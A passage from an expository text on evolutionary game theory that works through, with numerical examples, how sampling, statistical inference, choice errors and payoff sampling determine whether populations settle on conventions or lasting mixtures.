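At a stationary state, p₁ = w₁(p₂) and p₂ = w₂(p₁). Its stability depends on both slopes, w₁′ and w₂′. If chance adds one percentage point to p₂, the share of group 1's newcomers who choose a rises by about w₁′ points. If the share in group 1 as a whole rises by that much, the share among group 2's newcomers rises by w₁′·w₂′ points. The disturbance dies out if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that the groups always converge to a stationary state rather than cycling indefinitely.

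If two groups have the same payoffs and the same mix of sample sizes, the stable states are exactly those of the one-population model. Whenever a is less common in group 1 than in group 2, newcomers in group 1 see more of it than newcomers in group 2 do, so the gap closes. New stable states can arise only when the groups have opposed payoffs.

### Bargaining as a coordination game

In the hawk–dove game, two people contest something of value. Arigapudi and colleagues use a version in which a buyer and a seller haggle over a house, and each can insist on a favourable price (hawk) or give way (dove). The table shows the payoff to the person choosing the row, where g and l are between 0 and 1.

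| | Other side insists | Other side gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0 | 1 + g |
| **Give way** | 1 − l | 1 |

Each person does best by doing the opposite of the other. So if members of one population meet at random and can't tell who has which role, then when nearly everyone makes the same choice, a person does better by making the other. This leads to a stable mixture of hawks, who insist, and doves, who give way, even when everyone is fully informed.

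This changes when players have distinct roles. If buyers always meet sellers, we can name the actions by the price they imply. Playing a means accepting the high price for a buyer and demanding it for a seller, while playing b means demanding the low price for a buyer and accepting it for a seller. Each player then does best by matching the other's action, so hawk–dove becomes a coordination game with two conventions, one at each price. The same holds for animals that can tell which of them reached a contested resource first.

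A buyer gains 1 − l by giving way to a seller who insists, and g by insisting when the seller gives way. For buyers, u is the ratio of these gains from matching, (1 − l)/g. The two gains are swapped for sellers, so their u is the inverse, g/(1 − l). Unless 1 − l equals g, u is therefore above 1 for one side and below 1 for the other.

As in the safe-choice game, a group with u above 1 doesn't necessarily earn more under convention a. If g and l are both 1/6, then u is 5 for buyers, but they earn 5/6 when the high price prevails and 7/6 when the low price does. A u of 5 means that accepting the high price is the better bet for a buyer who has no idea what sellers will do. "Preferring different outcomes" therefore has to mean having different risk-dominant actions. In the battle of the sexes, each group's risk-dominant action also corresponds to the outcome it likes better.

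Group 1 is the side whose risk-dominant action is a, so that u₁ stays above 1. That side is the buyers if giving way is risk-dominant, and the sellers if insisting is.

A mismatch in this game means either that both sides insist on their preferred price, and the deal usually fails, or that both give way and settle on a price in between. The players can lose much more in one case than in the other.

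### Uniform samples still lead to a convention

Opposed preferences don't sustain a mixture on their own. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if everyone within each group has the same sample size, and both groups' sizes are at least two, the groups coordinate from almost every starting point. The two sizes may differ, because the variety that matters is within a group. For example, a market in which every buyer sees two sellers and every seller sees a thousand buyers still settles on a single price.

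The proof extends the argument about crossings for one population. Combining the two stationarity conditions gives p₁ = w₁(w₂(p₁)), so each stationary state corresponds to a point where the combined curve w₁(w₂(p)) meets the diagonal. The slopes of w₁ and w₂ each have a single peak. The slope of the combined curve does too, because the sign of its second derivative depends on how an expression that falls as p rises compares with one that rises, so the sign can change only once. The combined curve therefore crosses the diagonal at most once between the corners.

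This crossing must be unstable because it is next to convention a, which is stable, and two neighbouring stationary states can't both be stable. Convention a is stable because, with u₁ above 1, a member of group 1 who sees at least two people doesn't switch from a after seeing only one of them play b.

Take u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 1/5, with samples of three on both sides. A newcomer in group 1 chooses a if she sees it at all, and a newcomer in group 2 chooses it only if all three people she sees play it:

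w₁(p₂) = 1 − (1 − p₂)³ and w₂(p₁) = p₁³.

The interior stationary state is (0.68, 0.32). Both slopes there are 1.4, and their product, 1.95, is well above 1. Because the two groups are mirror images, the boundary between the conventions is the line where p₁ + p₂ = 1. In bargaining, the side that starts with the larger share of hawks wins. If 40 per cent of sellers and 35 per cent of buyers insist at the start, all sellers end up insisting and all buyers giving way.

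Fully informed groups behave similarly. Arigapudi and colleagues note in their earlier paper that buyers and sellers in a hawk–dove game move to one of the two conventions from almost every starting point, under any process in which the action with the higher payoff always becomes more common.

### Stable mismatches in most meetings

Arigapudi and colleagues illustrate the result with u₁ = 20 and u₂ = 1/20, where half of the newcomers in each group see three people and half see 1,000. The groups can settle at p₁ = 0.77 and p₂ = 0.23, where 65 per cent of pairs mismatch.

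With u₁ = 20, action a is the better choice for group 1 when at least 4.8 per cent of group 2 plays it. At the stable state 23 per cent do, so the well-informed half of group 1 all choose a. Likewise, b is the better choice for group 2 when at least 4.8 per cent of group 1 plays it, and 23 per cent do, so the well-informed half of group 2 all choose b. Well-informed members of the two groups therefore always mismatch with each other, even though each chooses the best action given what the other group is doing.

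The newcomers with three observations keep this standoff going. In group 1, such a newcomer chooses b only if all three people she sees play b, which happens with probability 0.77³, or 46 per cent. Half of that is 23 per cent, the share of group 1 that plays b. The same calculation, with the actions swapped, gives the 23 per cent of group 2 that plays a. If nobody had a small sample, this state couldn't last, because all of group 1 would be playing a against a group that never did, and its newcomers would notice and choose b instead.

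The well-informed don't react to small disturbances, because 23 per cent is far from the 4.8 per cent at which they would change their minds. Only the others respond, and each group's response has a slope of 0.89. Because this is slightly below 1, the groups return to the mixture, but slowly. When the use of a rises slightly in both groups at once, half of the deviation takes more than six average stays to disappear.

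Both conventions are also stable in this example, because no newcomer sees only one person. Which of the three states the groups reach depends on where they start, and most starting points lead to the mixture. Arigapudi and colleagues report a basin of attraction covering 87 per cent of starting points, but they report it for their other example, where practically every starting point leads to the mixture. The figure fits this example instead, since following the equations from different starting points gives about 88 per cent.

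Their theorem is more general. Take any distributions of sample sizes and enlarge the samples of half of each group by enough. If u₁ and 1/u₂ are large enough, there is a stable state in which more than half of all pairs mismatch. The reason for the one-half is that the proof finds a stable state with p₁ above 1/2 and p₂ below it. The mismatch rate, p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), equals

1/2 + 2(p₁ − 1/2)(1/2 − p₂),

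which exceeds one half whenever the two groups lie on opposite sides of an even split.

When the small samples have size three, the proof requires u₁ and 1/u₂ to exceed 15, which is stricter than necessary. If the well-informed half knows the shares exactly, the state (0.77, 0.23) exists and is stable for any u₁ = 1/u₂ above about 3.4. Below that value, a 23 per cent share is too small for the well-informed to keep choosing their own side's favourite.

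### What the mismatches cost

The same 65 per cent rate of miscoordination can do almost no harm or severe harm, depending on the payoffs. When g and l are both 1/21, giving way is the better bet, and 23 per cent of each side insist. Both parties insist in only 5 per cent of meetings, and both give way and split the difference in 59 per cent. The average payoff is 0.95, compared with 1 under either convention.

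When g and l are both 20/21, the standard form of the game is the same, but insisting is the better bet. 77 per cent of each side insist, so both sides insist in 59 per cent of meetings, and the average payoff drops to 0.41. A measured rate of failed deals in a housing or car market therefore corresponds to only one of the two kinds of mismatch in the model.

### A few poorly informed people are enough

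In one population with u between 1 and 2, a mixture can last only if more than half of newcomers have samples of two, but with two opposed groups a small minority can be enough. Arigapudi and colleagues showed in the earlier paper that if the share of people with samples of k is below 1/k and everyone else has a sufficiently large sample, a lopsided enough hawk–dove game has a stable mixture in which both sides insist equally often. In their example, g and l are both 0.95, 30 per cent of people see two others, and 70 per cent see 50. Solving the equations gives a state in which 80 per cent of each side insist and 65 per cent of meetings pair two hawks. By their calculation, about 88 per cent of starting points lead to this state.

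The minority can be smaller still. If 5 per cent of each group see two people, the rest know the shares exactly, and u₁ = 1/u₂ = 25, then the stationary condition is p₁ = 1 − 0.05·p₁², which gives p₁ = 0.954 and p₂ = 0.046. The two people mismatch in 91 per cent of meetings. If insisting is the better bet, this is a market where nearly everyone insists because one person in 22 on the other side gives in, and a deal with that person is worth the wait. The people who give in do so because both of the opponents they saw were insisting.

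Such a state survives a disturbance only if enough people still give in afterwards. The well-informed need at least 3.8 per cent of the other group to give in, and 4.6 per cent do, a margin of only 0.8 percentage points. The margin is wider when the payoffs are more lopsided.

### How large is a large sample?

For any fixed game, Kaniovski and Young's result still applies, so groups whose samples are all large enough reach a convention. Arigapudi and colleagues point out that how large the samples must be depends on the payoffs. For any minimum sample size, some payoffs are extreme enough to allow a stable state in which most pairs mismatch, even though everyone's sample meets that minimum.

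Even a sample of 100 can be small when preferences are strong. If u₁ = 200, a member of group 1 who sees 100 people does better choosing a even if only one of them plays a, since 100 is below the cutoff of u₁ + 1. The same is true of someone who sees two people in a game with weaker preferences. Suppose also that u₂ = 1/200, and that 1 per cent of each group see 100 people while the others know the shares exactly. The groups then have a stable state at p₁ = 0.994 and p₂ = 0.006, where 99 per cent of meetings are mismatches.

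When many people are poorly informed, "sufficiently extreme" payoffs can be very extreme. If half of each group see 100 people, the proof requires u₁ to be above about 2¹⁰¹, a 31-digit number. The theorem on limits is therefore more useful for correcting a mathematical impression than for describing a market. The example with 1 per cent is more relevant, because a payoff ratio of 200 could arise when the loss from a missed deal is small compared with the gain from a rare good one.

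### When neither convention can last

In the examples so far, play that starts close enough to a convention still reaches it. For some mixes of sample sizes, however, both conventions are unstable, and the groups end up in a mixture whenever both actions are in use at the start.

The test multiplies the rates at which a rare action spreads in each group. Near convention a, let ε₁ and ε₂ be the small shares of the groups that play b. As in one population with u above 1, a newcomer in group 1 who sees one b-player chooses b only if she has seen nobody else. The share of group 1's newcomers who choose b is therefore θ₁(1)·ε₂. In group 2, where b is the risk-dominant action, one sighting is enough for anyone with a sample smaller than 1/u₂ + 1. The share there is M₂·ε₁, where M₂ is group 2's truncated mean sample size, so

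dε₁/dt = θ₁(1)·ε₂ − ε₁ and dε₂/dt = M₂·ε₁ − ε₂.

Each b-player in group 1 leads M₂ newcomers in group 2 to choose b, and each of those leads θ₁(1) newcomers in group 1 to do so. One full round trip multiplies the number of b-players by θ₁(1)·M₂. The situation resembles a disease that passes between mosquitoes and people, which can spread even if infected people rarely pass it on, provided that infected mosquitoes make up for it. In the long run, the number of b-players grows at the rate √(θ₁(1)·M₂) − 1, so convention a is unstable if

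θ₁(1)·M₂ > 1.

The same reasoning near convention b, with the groups' roles exchanged, gives the condition θ₂(1)·M₁ > 1, where M₁ counts samples of up to u₁ + 1. If both products exceed 1, the groups leave the neighbourhood of either convention. Since they must converge to some stationary state, they converge to a mixture. If either product is below 1, at least one convention is stable.

In an example from Arigapudi and colleagues, u₁ = 5, u₂ = 1/5, and half of each group sees one person while the other half sees five. Both sample sizes are below the cutoff of six, so the truncated mean is ½·1 + ½·5 = 3. Multiplying this by the share with a sample of one, ½, gives 1.5 at both conventions. A rare action doubles in frequency about every three average stays.

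All starts except the two exact conventions lead to (0.63, 0.37). To check this state, note that a copier in group 1 chooses a with probability p₂, and a newcomer with five observations chooses it unless all five people play b. Together they give

p₁ = ½·0.37 + ½·(1 − 0.63⁵) ≈ 0.63,

and group 2's equation is the mirror image. About 54 per cent of pairs mismatch. If this is a bargaining game where insisting is the better bet (g = l = 5/6), two hawks meet in 40 per cent of cases and the average payoff is 0.60. If giving way is the better bet, two hawks meet in 13 per cent of cases and the average payoff is 0.87.

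### Why it takes copiers and opposed preferences

Both groups need some members who see only one person. At convention a, only these members of group 1 would switch to b after seeing it once, and at convention b, only these members of group 2 would switch to a. Without them, a rare action would spread into one group and stop there. But if everyone sees only one person, each product is exactly 1 and nothing pushes the groups away from a convention. Some people must therefore have larger samples that are still below the cutoff.

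Suppose the two groups are mirror images, and in each group a share x are copiers, who see one person, while the rest see k, with k below the cutoff. The product is then x·(x + (1 − x)·k), which exceeds 1 when x lies between 1/(k − 1) and 1. With k = 5, more than a quarter of each group must be copiers, and with k = 3, more than half. With k = 2, no share is enough. So k must be at least 3, and 3 is below the cutoff only if u₁ is above 2. Nearly balanced games therefore always keep a stable convention.

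Giving some people better information can therefore destabilize a convention, and giving them even more can make it stable again. In an example from Arigapudi and colleagues, g = l = 0.25, so u₁ = 3. Three quarters of people see one person and the rest see two. The product is 0.75 × 1.25, or 15/16, and both conventions are stable. If the second group sees three people instead, the product rises to 9/8, both conventions become unstable, and the population converges to the mixture from every other starting point. If that group sees ten, a single sighting is no longer enough to change its members' choice. The product falls to 9/16, and the conventions are stable again.

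Both conventions can be unstable only if the groups have opposed preferences, because each group then helps destabilize the convention it likes less. If u₁ and u₂ were both above 1, a single sighting of b would move only the copiers in each group, and the product at convention a would be θ₁(1)·θ₂(1). The product of two shares can't exceed 1, so convention a could not be unstable in this way. Groups that agree on the risk-dominant action can still have a stable mixture of the kind found in one population, but at least one convention is stable too.

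In the earlier paper, Arigapudi and colleagues examined 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes for hawk–dove games, with the same distribution of sample sizes on both sides. In 90 per cent of them, populations reached a convention from nearly every start. In the other 10 per cent, nearly every start led to a mixture in which both sides insist equally often. All of these cases combined small samples with larger ones and had payoffs far from balanced. Simulations of ten of these combinations with 1,000 agents, each run 100 times, gave qualitatively the same results. Arigapudi and colleagues chose which combinations to examine, so the 10 per cent is not an estimate of how many real markets would behave this way.

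## How agents interpret a sample and err in choosing

In the models so far, a newcomer who sees one a-player in a sample of five acts as if exactly a fifth of the population plays a. Except in the models with random errors, she also always picks the better action given that estimate. But a real person who sees five b-players might still suspect that a few people play a, and one who works out that b is slightly better might choose a anyway.

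### From a sample to an estimate

In Salant and Cherry's *Statistical Inference in Games* (2020), a player uses an "inference procedure" to turn her sample into an estimate, a probability distribution over the possible shares of the population choosing action a. The only requirement is that seeing more people choose a in a sample of a given size shifts the estimate towards higher shares. The player then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under her estimate. A sampling equilibrium with statistical inference is Osborne and Rubinstein's sampling equilibrium, except that players respond to estimates instead of directly to their samples. The sample can also represent the few past encounters that a player still remembers.

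The simplest procedure is to use the sample mean as the estimate of the population share, as newcomers have done so far. A Bayesian newcomer instead combines the sample with a prior belief. If she initially considers every population share equally likely, the mean of her updated belief after seeing X a-players among k agents is (X + 1)/(k + 2). This is the sample mean she would get if her sample had one more a-player and one more b-player.

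In the safe-choice game, where u = 3.2, action a is the better choice if at least 23.8 per cent of others play it.

| Sample | Sample mean | Choice | Bayesian estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No a-players among 2 | 0% | b | 25.0% | a |
| No a-players among 5 | 0% | b | 14.3% | b |
| 1 a-player among 5 | 20.0% | b | 28.6% | a |
| 1 a-player among 7 | 14.3% | b | 22.2% | b |

The second and third rows together show that the estimate agents use can change which convention survives. When everyone sees five others, the b convention is stable if they trust the sample mean. If they use the Bayesian estimate instead, seeing one person play a is enough to make them choose it, so a takes over from any start where someone plays it. In general, this prior raises the largest sample in which one sighting of a is enough from u + 1 to 2u. In the first row, Bayesian newcomers who see only two others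 choose a whatever they see, so a population of them abandons b even if nobody plays a at the start.

A uniform prior pulls estimates towards an even split and so favours the risk-dominant action. It matters less in nearly balanced games. With u = 1.2, it leads to the same choice as the sample mean for every sample of up to eight. It also leaves the lasting mixture with u = 1.5 and 18 per cent a-players unchanged, because newcomers who see two others still choose a exactly when they see at least one a-player. With a more sceptical prior, under which these newcomers reason as if they had also seen one a-player and three b-players, seeing a once gives them an estimate of only 2/6. This is below the 40 per cent they need to choose a, so the mixture collapses and the population returns to b.

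### When different estimates lead to the same choice

Salant and Cherry call a procedure unbiased if the average of the estimate always equals the sample mean. Several procedures are unbiased, though Bayesian updating from a proper prior is not. One of them describes a player who claims complete ignorance. If everyone in her sample plays the same action, she concludes that everyone in the population does. If she sees one a-player and one b-player, she considers every possible share of a-players in the population equally likely.

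In a two-player coordination game, all unbiased procedures lead to the same choice because expected payoffs depend only on the average of the estimate. If that average is m, the expected payoff is u·m from a and 1 − m from b. After seeing one player of each kind, the ignorant player and a player who is sure of an even split both expect u/2 from a and 1/2 from b. The earlier results on sampling therefore hold even if players doubt that a small sample matches the population exactly, as long as their estimates are unbiased.

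If a newcomer with an unbiased procedure sees only b-players, their estimate of the share of players not playing b must average zero. Since that share cannot be negative, the newcomer must be certain that everyone plays b. Conventions therefore remain stationary under any unbiased procedure. Segismundo and Luis Izquierdo show this for all strict Nash equilibria and note that such states may still be unstable.

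The procedures no longer lead to the same choice when payoffs aren't proportional to the population share. In a minimum-effort game with groups of seven, high effort pays off only if all six partners make it too. A newcomer sees two players, one of whom is a slacker. If she takes this as proof that exactly half of the population slacks, she puts the chance of six willing partners at 1 in 64. If she considers every share equally likely, the chance is 1 in 7, because she allows for populations where almost nobody slacks. When high effort has a cost of 0.1, it is worth making if it succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time, so she slacks under the first interpretation but not the second.

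### How many equilibria there are

Most of Salant and Cherry's results concern situations where people want to avoid crowds, such as driving on a congested road. Each player gets a personal benefit from the action, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, and loses an amount that rises ever more steeply with the share α who take it. Each combination of inference procedure and sample size has exactly one equilibrium. Players who see more drivers are less willing to drive, so the response curve slopes downwards and can cross the 45-degree line only once. Mixing sample sizes doesn't change this, because an average of falling curves also falls. The multiple equilibria in the earlier sections therefore depend on people wanting to do what others do.

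Sample size still affects how many people take the action. If the cost is α⁴ and players use the sample mean, the share taking the action is 50 per cent with one observation, 60 per cent with two and 64 per cent with three, compared with 72 per cent in the Nash equilibrium. Overestimating the share raises the estimated cost by more than underestimating it lowers the estimate, so players overestimate the cost on average. More dispersed estimates also raise the average estimated cost. With two observations, the share falls from 60 to 57 per cent if players use the ignorant player's procedure instead of the sample mean.

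Salant and Cherry also use matching in their model of a product that becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Consumers differ in their cost of adoption. The benefit is S-shaped, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as adoption rises. With fully informed consumers, there are three equilibria, with low, middling and high adoption. Salant and Cherry prove that there is only one when samples are small enough, and at most three when they are larger. In the case they plot, the shift from one equilibrium to more than one occurs between samples of four and five observations.

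Some invented numbers illustrate the reason. Suppose the share of consumers willing to adopt depends on their estimate of current adoption like this.

| Estimated share of adopters | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumers willing to adopt** | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% |

Consumers who see one other person can only estimate adoption at 0 or 1, so the steep middle of the S never affects them. The response curve is the straight line 0.05 + 0.9p, and adoption settles at 50 per cent. Samples of two happen to give the same line. With samples of three, estimates of 1/3 and 2/3 become possible, and the curve is steep enough to cross the diagonal three times. Adoption then settles at about 7 or 93 per cent, depending on where it starts.

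In this example, the population stays evenly split indefinitely when everyone takes a sample of two. The theorem that equal sample sizes lead to coordination assumes that payoffs are the same for everyone, or for everyone within each of two groups. If personal costs vary enough, a population can remain divided even when there are no differences in information.

Sawa and Wu (2023), in *Statistical inference in evolutionary dynamics*, study how populations with such diverse preferences change over time. They prove that in two-action games the population always converges to a sampling equilibrium with statistical inference. When players want to avoid each other's action, there is only one equilibrium, so every population reaches it. Coordination games can have several, so convergence alone doesn't determine which one a population reaches.

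### When popularity determines how much people know

In all these models, a player knows the payoff of each action against any given population. Often people also have to learn from other users how good an option is, and they hear less about options that few people use. *Representative Sampling Equilibrium* (Danenberg and Spiegler, 2022) analyses this effect in a choice between two smartphones, where nobody cares about having the same phone as others. A consumer hears n reports, divided between the phones in proportion to their popularity, and buys the phone with the better average report.

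Let t be the true difference in quality, measured in standard deviations of a single report, and q the share of consumers who choose the better phone. The equilibrium condition is

q = Φ(t·√(n·q·(1 − q))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the worse phone loses users, the factor 1 − q shrinks, reports about it become scarce, and consumers judge it less accurately. Inaccurate judgements help the worse option, because accurate ones would always go against it.

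With t = 1 and ten reports, 14 per cent of consumers choose the worse phone, compared with 6 per cent if they heard five reports about each phone. With 100 reports, the share is still 3.4 per cent, compared with less than one in a million if the reports were evenly divided. With 1,000 reports, it is 0.6 per cent. Danenberg and Spiegler prove that the errors vanish as n grows, but extremely slowly.

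These figures suggest that people can learn little about a rare option, even from a large sample, if they must also use the sample to learn how well that option works. The figures don't apply directly to the standard coordination game, where newcomers know u and only need to count choices.

### Sampling combined with errors in choice

Osawa keeps the sample mean as the estimate and adds logit choice with error parameter η, as in Kreindler and Young's model. In the standard game, an agent who sees j a-players among k estimates that a pays more than b by

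d(j) = (u + 1)·j/k − 1.

The logit rule turns this estimate into a probability of choosing a. Averaging that probability over the samples she might draw gives the response curve

L(p) = Σ Pr(X(k, p) = j) · 1/(1 + e^(−d(j)/η)), summed over j from 0 to k.

A sampling logit equilibrium is a state where L(p) = p. As η approaches zero, the rule becomes the sampling best response of the earlier sections. As k grows, it becomes ordinary logit choice by fully informed agents.

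With u = 2, η = 0.34 and samples of three, an agent who sees no a-players chooses a 5 per cent of the time. This rises to 50 per cent if the agent sees one a-player, 95 per cent with two and 99.7 per cent with three. If 10 per cent of the population plays a, 18 per cent of revising agents choose it, compared with 11 per cent if they knew the true share.

### The variance premium

The gap between 18 and 11 per cent comes from the same effect that helped new actions spread in Kreindler and Young's model. In that model, samples that overstated the share of the worse action had more influence than samples that understated it.

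Osawa calls this advantage the variance premium and gives a formula for large samples. Let P be the probability that a fully informed agent chooses a. The probability under sampling is then approximately P·(1 + v), where

v = (1 − P)·(1 − 2P)·(u + 1)²·p(1 − p) / (2kη²).

The factor 1 − 2P is positive when a is the worse choice and negative when it is the better one, so the premium always favours the worse action. The term p(1 − p) reflects how much samples vary. They vary most when the population is evenly divided and not at all at a convention. With u = 2, p = 0.2, η = 0.5 and samples of 20, P is 31.0 per cent. The formula gives 32.2 per cent, and the exact figure is 32.0 per cent. Agents behave as if the payoff from a were about 0.03 higher than it is.

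The formula requires kη² to be well above 1, so the sample must be larger when agents respond more sharply to payoffs. At η = 0.1, Osawa puts the relevant sample sizes in the hundreds. If errors shrink as samples grow, so that √k·η approaches a constant, the effect of sampling never becomes a minor correction, however large the sample. Osawa shows that the mixed equilibrium of a two-action coordination game remains unstable in that case too.

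A related "curvature premium" arises when payoffs aren't proportional to the population share. In the minimum-effort game with groups of seven, if 90 per cent of players choose high effort, a player's six partners all do so 53 per cent of the time. Newcomers who see two players and assume the population matches that sample put the chance at 81 per cent on average, because most of them see only high effort and conclude that everyone chooses it. Osawa notes that this premium, unlike the first, depends on how people turn samples into payoff estimates and could disappear under another method.

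### One equilibrium or three

For small samples, Osawa has an exact result. A two-action coordination game with u > 1 has a single sampling logit equilibrium at every level of error if and only if

k ≤ u + 1.

This condition means that a single sighting of a makes it at least as good as b. The first sighting then raises the probability of choosing a by at least as much as the second, the second by more than the third, and so on. Averaging over samples preserves this pattern, so the response curve never bends upwards. The curve starts above the diagonal, because some agents choose a by mistake even when nobody plays it, and ends below the diagonal, so the two cross exactly once.

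When the sample size k is larger than u + 1, samples with one a-player or none favour b. If errors are rare enough, there are then three equilibria, one near each convention and an unstable one in between. With u = 2, the equilibrium is therefore unique at every level of error for samples of up to three, but there are three equilibria for samples of four or more when errors are rare enough.

Even then, the equilibrium near b disappears if agents err often enough. The next table gives the thresholds for u = 2, found by solving the equations numerically. The error rate is the probability that an agent who sees only b-players chooses a.

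| Sample size | Error rate above which the equilibrium near b disappears |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Any |
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | 4.2% |

Increasing the sample from three observations to four thus makes little practical difference unless agents err less than once in 250 choices. Errors matter more when the sample is larger.

Errors also matter when everyone sees just one other agent, because without them every state is stationary. Osawa proves that with errors there is one equilibrium in any game and that every population converges to it. With u = 1.2 and an error rate of 5 per cent, 64 per cent of the population ends up playing a, and 46 per cent of meetings are mismatches. At an error rate of 1 per cent, 71 per cent play a. Copying doesn't change the shares, so the split depends only on how often agents err in each direction. An agent who sees a b-player chooses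 a about 1.8 times as often as an agent who sees an a-player chooses b when the error rate is 5 per cent, and about 2.5 times as often when it is 1 per cent.

### Do mixtures survive errors?

Osawa gives everyone the same sample size and leaves mixed sample sizes for later work. Adding logit errors to the earlier examples shows that some mixtures are much more fragile than others.

In the one-population mixture with u = 1.5, 55 per cent of newcomers see two others and the rest know the exact share playing a. Without errors in choosing, that share is 18 per cent. At η = 0.1, an agent facing only b-players almost never chooses a. Newcomers who see one a-player in a sample of two estimate that a is better by only 0.25, and they choose b 8 per cent of the time. Each rare a-player therefore leads to about 1.02 new ones instead of 1.1, and the mixture survives with only 4 per cent playing a. At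 η = 0.3, errors by the newcomers who know the exact share raise the number of a-players instead, and a takes over.

Errors in choosing hardly change the mixture between two opposed groups. In the example where each group values its preferred match at 20 and the other at 1, half of each group see three people. An agent who sees one of the three play the preferred action estimates its advantage at 6, so agents who see it at all almost never err. If 5 per cent of those who see only the less preferred action err, the share of each group playing its preferred action rises from 77 to 78 per cent, and about 65 per cent of meetings are still mismatches.

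### Mixed levels of error

Differences in how often agents err can also substitute for differences in sample size. In their online appendix, Arigapudi and colleagues assume that all agents know the exact population shares and choose by logit. Their main example has u = 2.5. Here, 55 per cent of agents have a moderate level of error (η = 0.55) and 45 per cent have almost none (η = 0.01). The population has a stable state in which 21 per cent of agents play a, so a third of meetings are mismatches.

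Either group on its own would coordinate. If everyone had η = 0.55, the population would move to a state where 99 per cent play a, because errors at that level are enough to start the spread of a. If everyone had η = 0.01 and the population started at b, it would stay there. In the mixed population, the error-prone agents keep a in use, while the precise agents avoid it as long as its share is below 29 per cent. The two groups have the same effects as newcomers with small and large samples, respectively.

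Arigapudi and colleagues contrast this with a population where everyone has the same η. There, η must be about 1 to sustain a stable state with at least 10 per cent of agents playing each action. With η that high, 27 per cent of agents choose a even when everyone else plays b, which is implausibly often for such an obvious mistake. In the mixed population, only 8 per cent do. Averaged over every possible share of a-players, agents with the same η earn 85 per cent of the highest possible payoff, and those in the mixed population earn 96 per cent.

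The contrast exists at u = 2.5, but the 10 per cent benchmark makes it look larger. With uniform errors of 3 per cent, 6.5 per cent of agents play a and 12 per cent of meetings are mismatches. Slightly more frequent errors tip the population to a, so the share playing a never reaches 10 per cent while a is the rarer action. Uniform errors can have a larger effect in a nearly balanced game. With u = 1.2 and η = 0.4, 7.6 per cent of agents choose a when everyone else plays b. A population that starts at b then settles with 18.5 per cent playing a, and 30 per cent of meetings are mismatches.

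## Learning from payoffs in a few trials

A newcomer who chooses a file format by counting her colleagues' choices has to see those choices and know how much a match is worth in each format. If she lacks either piece of information, she can still use payoff sampling, in which she tries each format k times, each time with a new partner, and adopts the one with the higher average payoff. The mathematics is the same if she instead asks k users of each format how an exchange went.

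Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) introduced this rule in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, five years before their paper on voting. One of their examples is a driver who is new in town and doesn't know which roads are busy. She tries each route to work a few times and settles on the one that was fastest on average. She may reject the best route because she tried it on the day of a baseball game. Once she has chosen, she becomes part of the traffic the next newcomer meets.

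Osborne and Rubinstein defined the resting points of this process. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, added the dynamics and asked which resting points are stable. The equation dp/dt = w(p) − p still holds, but w(p) is now the probability that *a* does better in the newcomer's trials.

### Comparing results from different partners

A newcomer who observes others works out what both actions would have earned against the same people, whereas one who tries the actions herself compares payoffs earned against different people. The reduction to the standard game therefore no longer works. Subtracting the same amount from both payoffs against an a-player can now change her choice, because her trials of a and b may include different numbers of a-players.

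In the safe-choice game, a yields 3 against a b-player and 3.2 against an a-player, while b yields 4 against a b-player and 0 against an a-player. A newcomer who tries each action once chooses b if her trial of b meets a b-player, and a otherwise. So w(p) = p, and every state is stationary. In the standard form of the same game, with u = 3.2 and zeros for mismatches, she chooses a whenever her trial of a meets an a-player, and tosses a coin if neither trial produces a match. Then w(p) = p + ½p(1 − p), and a takes over from any starting state in which someone plays it. Sethi found both kinds of outcome among two-action coordination games.

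### How a dominated action survives

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Fully informed agents never choose such an action, and neither do agents who best respond to a sample. Sethi used a game of voluntary exchange from Osborne and Rubinstein to show that a strictly dominated action can survive under payoff sampling. Each player can give zero, one or two units. Each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3.

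| | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 1 | Partner gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give 0** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Give 1** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Give 2** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Giving nothing is always best, but if newcomers try each action once, a population in which nobody gives is unstable. Suppose a small share ε of the population gives one unit. A newcomer earns 4 if she meets one of these givers when she tries giving one unit, and 3 if she meets one when she tries giving two. Both are more than the 2 she most likely earns when she gives nothing. Since either trial can lead her to give, about 2ε of newcomers become givers, while only ε of the people leaving were givers.

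The population has a stable state in which 52 per cent give nothing, 28 per cent give one unit and 20 per cent give two. In Sethi's simulations, it reached this state whenever some people gave at the start. The average payoff there is about 3.4, compared with 2 when nobody gives. People gain because they all make the same mistake of crediting their own action for a high payoff that came from a generous partner.

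This kind of error disappears with enough trials. In *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) prove that if k is large enough, the whole population eventually plays a strictly dominant action (one that is better than every alternative whatever others do), as long as someone plays it at the start. But people must also consider the right alternatives. In one of their examples, the first action always pays 1, the second always pays 2, and the third pays 2 except against itself, when it pays nothing. If people compare their current action with only one other, chosen at random, and try each once, about 5 per cent of the population still plays the first action in the long run. Some of them compared it with the third action in a trial where the third action met itself and paid nothing.

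### One lucky trial

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 1 + g and the cooperator loses l. Both g and l are positive, so defection is strictly dominant. Let p be the share of the population that cooperates.

With one trial of each action, cooperation does better only if the newcomer met a cooperator when she cooperated and a defector when she defected. This has probability p(1 − p), so

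dp/dt = p(1 − p) − p = −p².

Cooperation therefore dies out from every starting point, as Sethi showed. The decline is slow, taking 98 times the average stay to go from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

More trials can reverse this result, as Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021) found in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*. Suppose nearly everyone defects and a newcomer tries each action k times. She meets a single cooperator in her cooperative trials with probability of about kε. Her total from cooperating is then 1 − (k − 1)·l, compared with zero from defecting. She chooses to cooperate if

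l < 1/(k − 1).

With two trials of each action, this means any l below 1. Each rare cooperator then leads about two newcomers to cooperate during an average stay, so universal defection is unstable.

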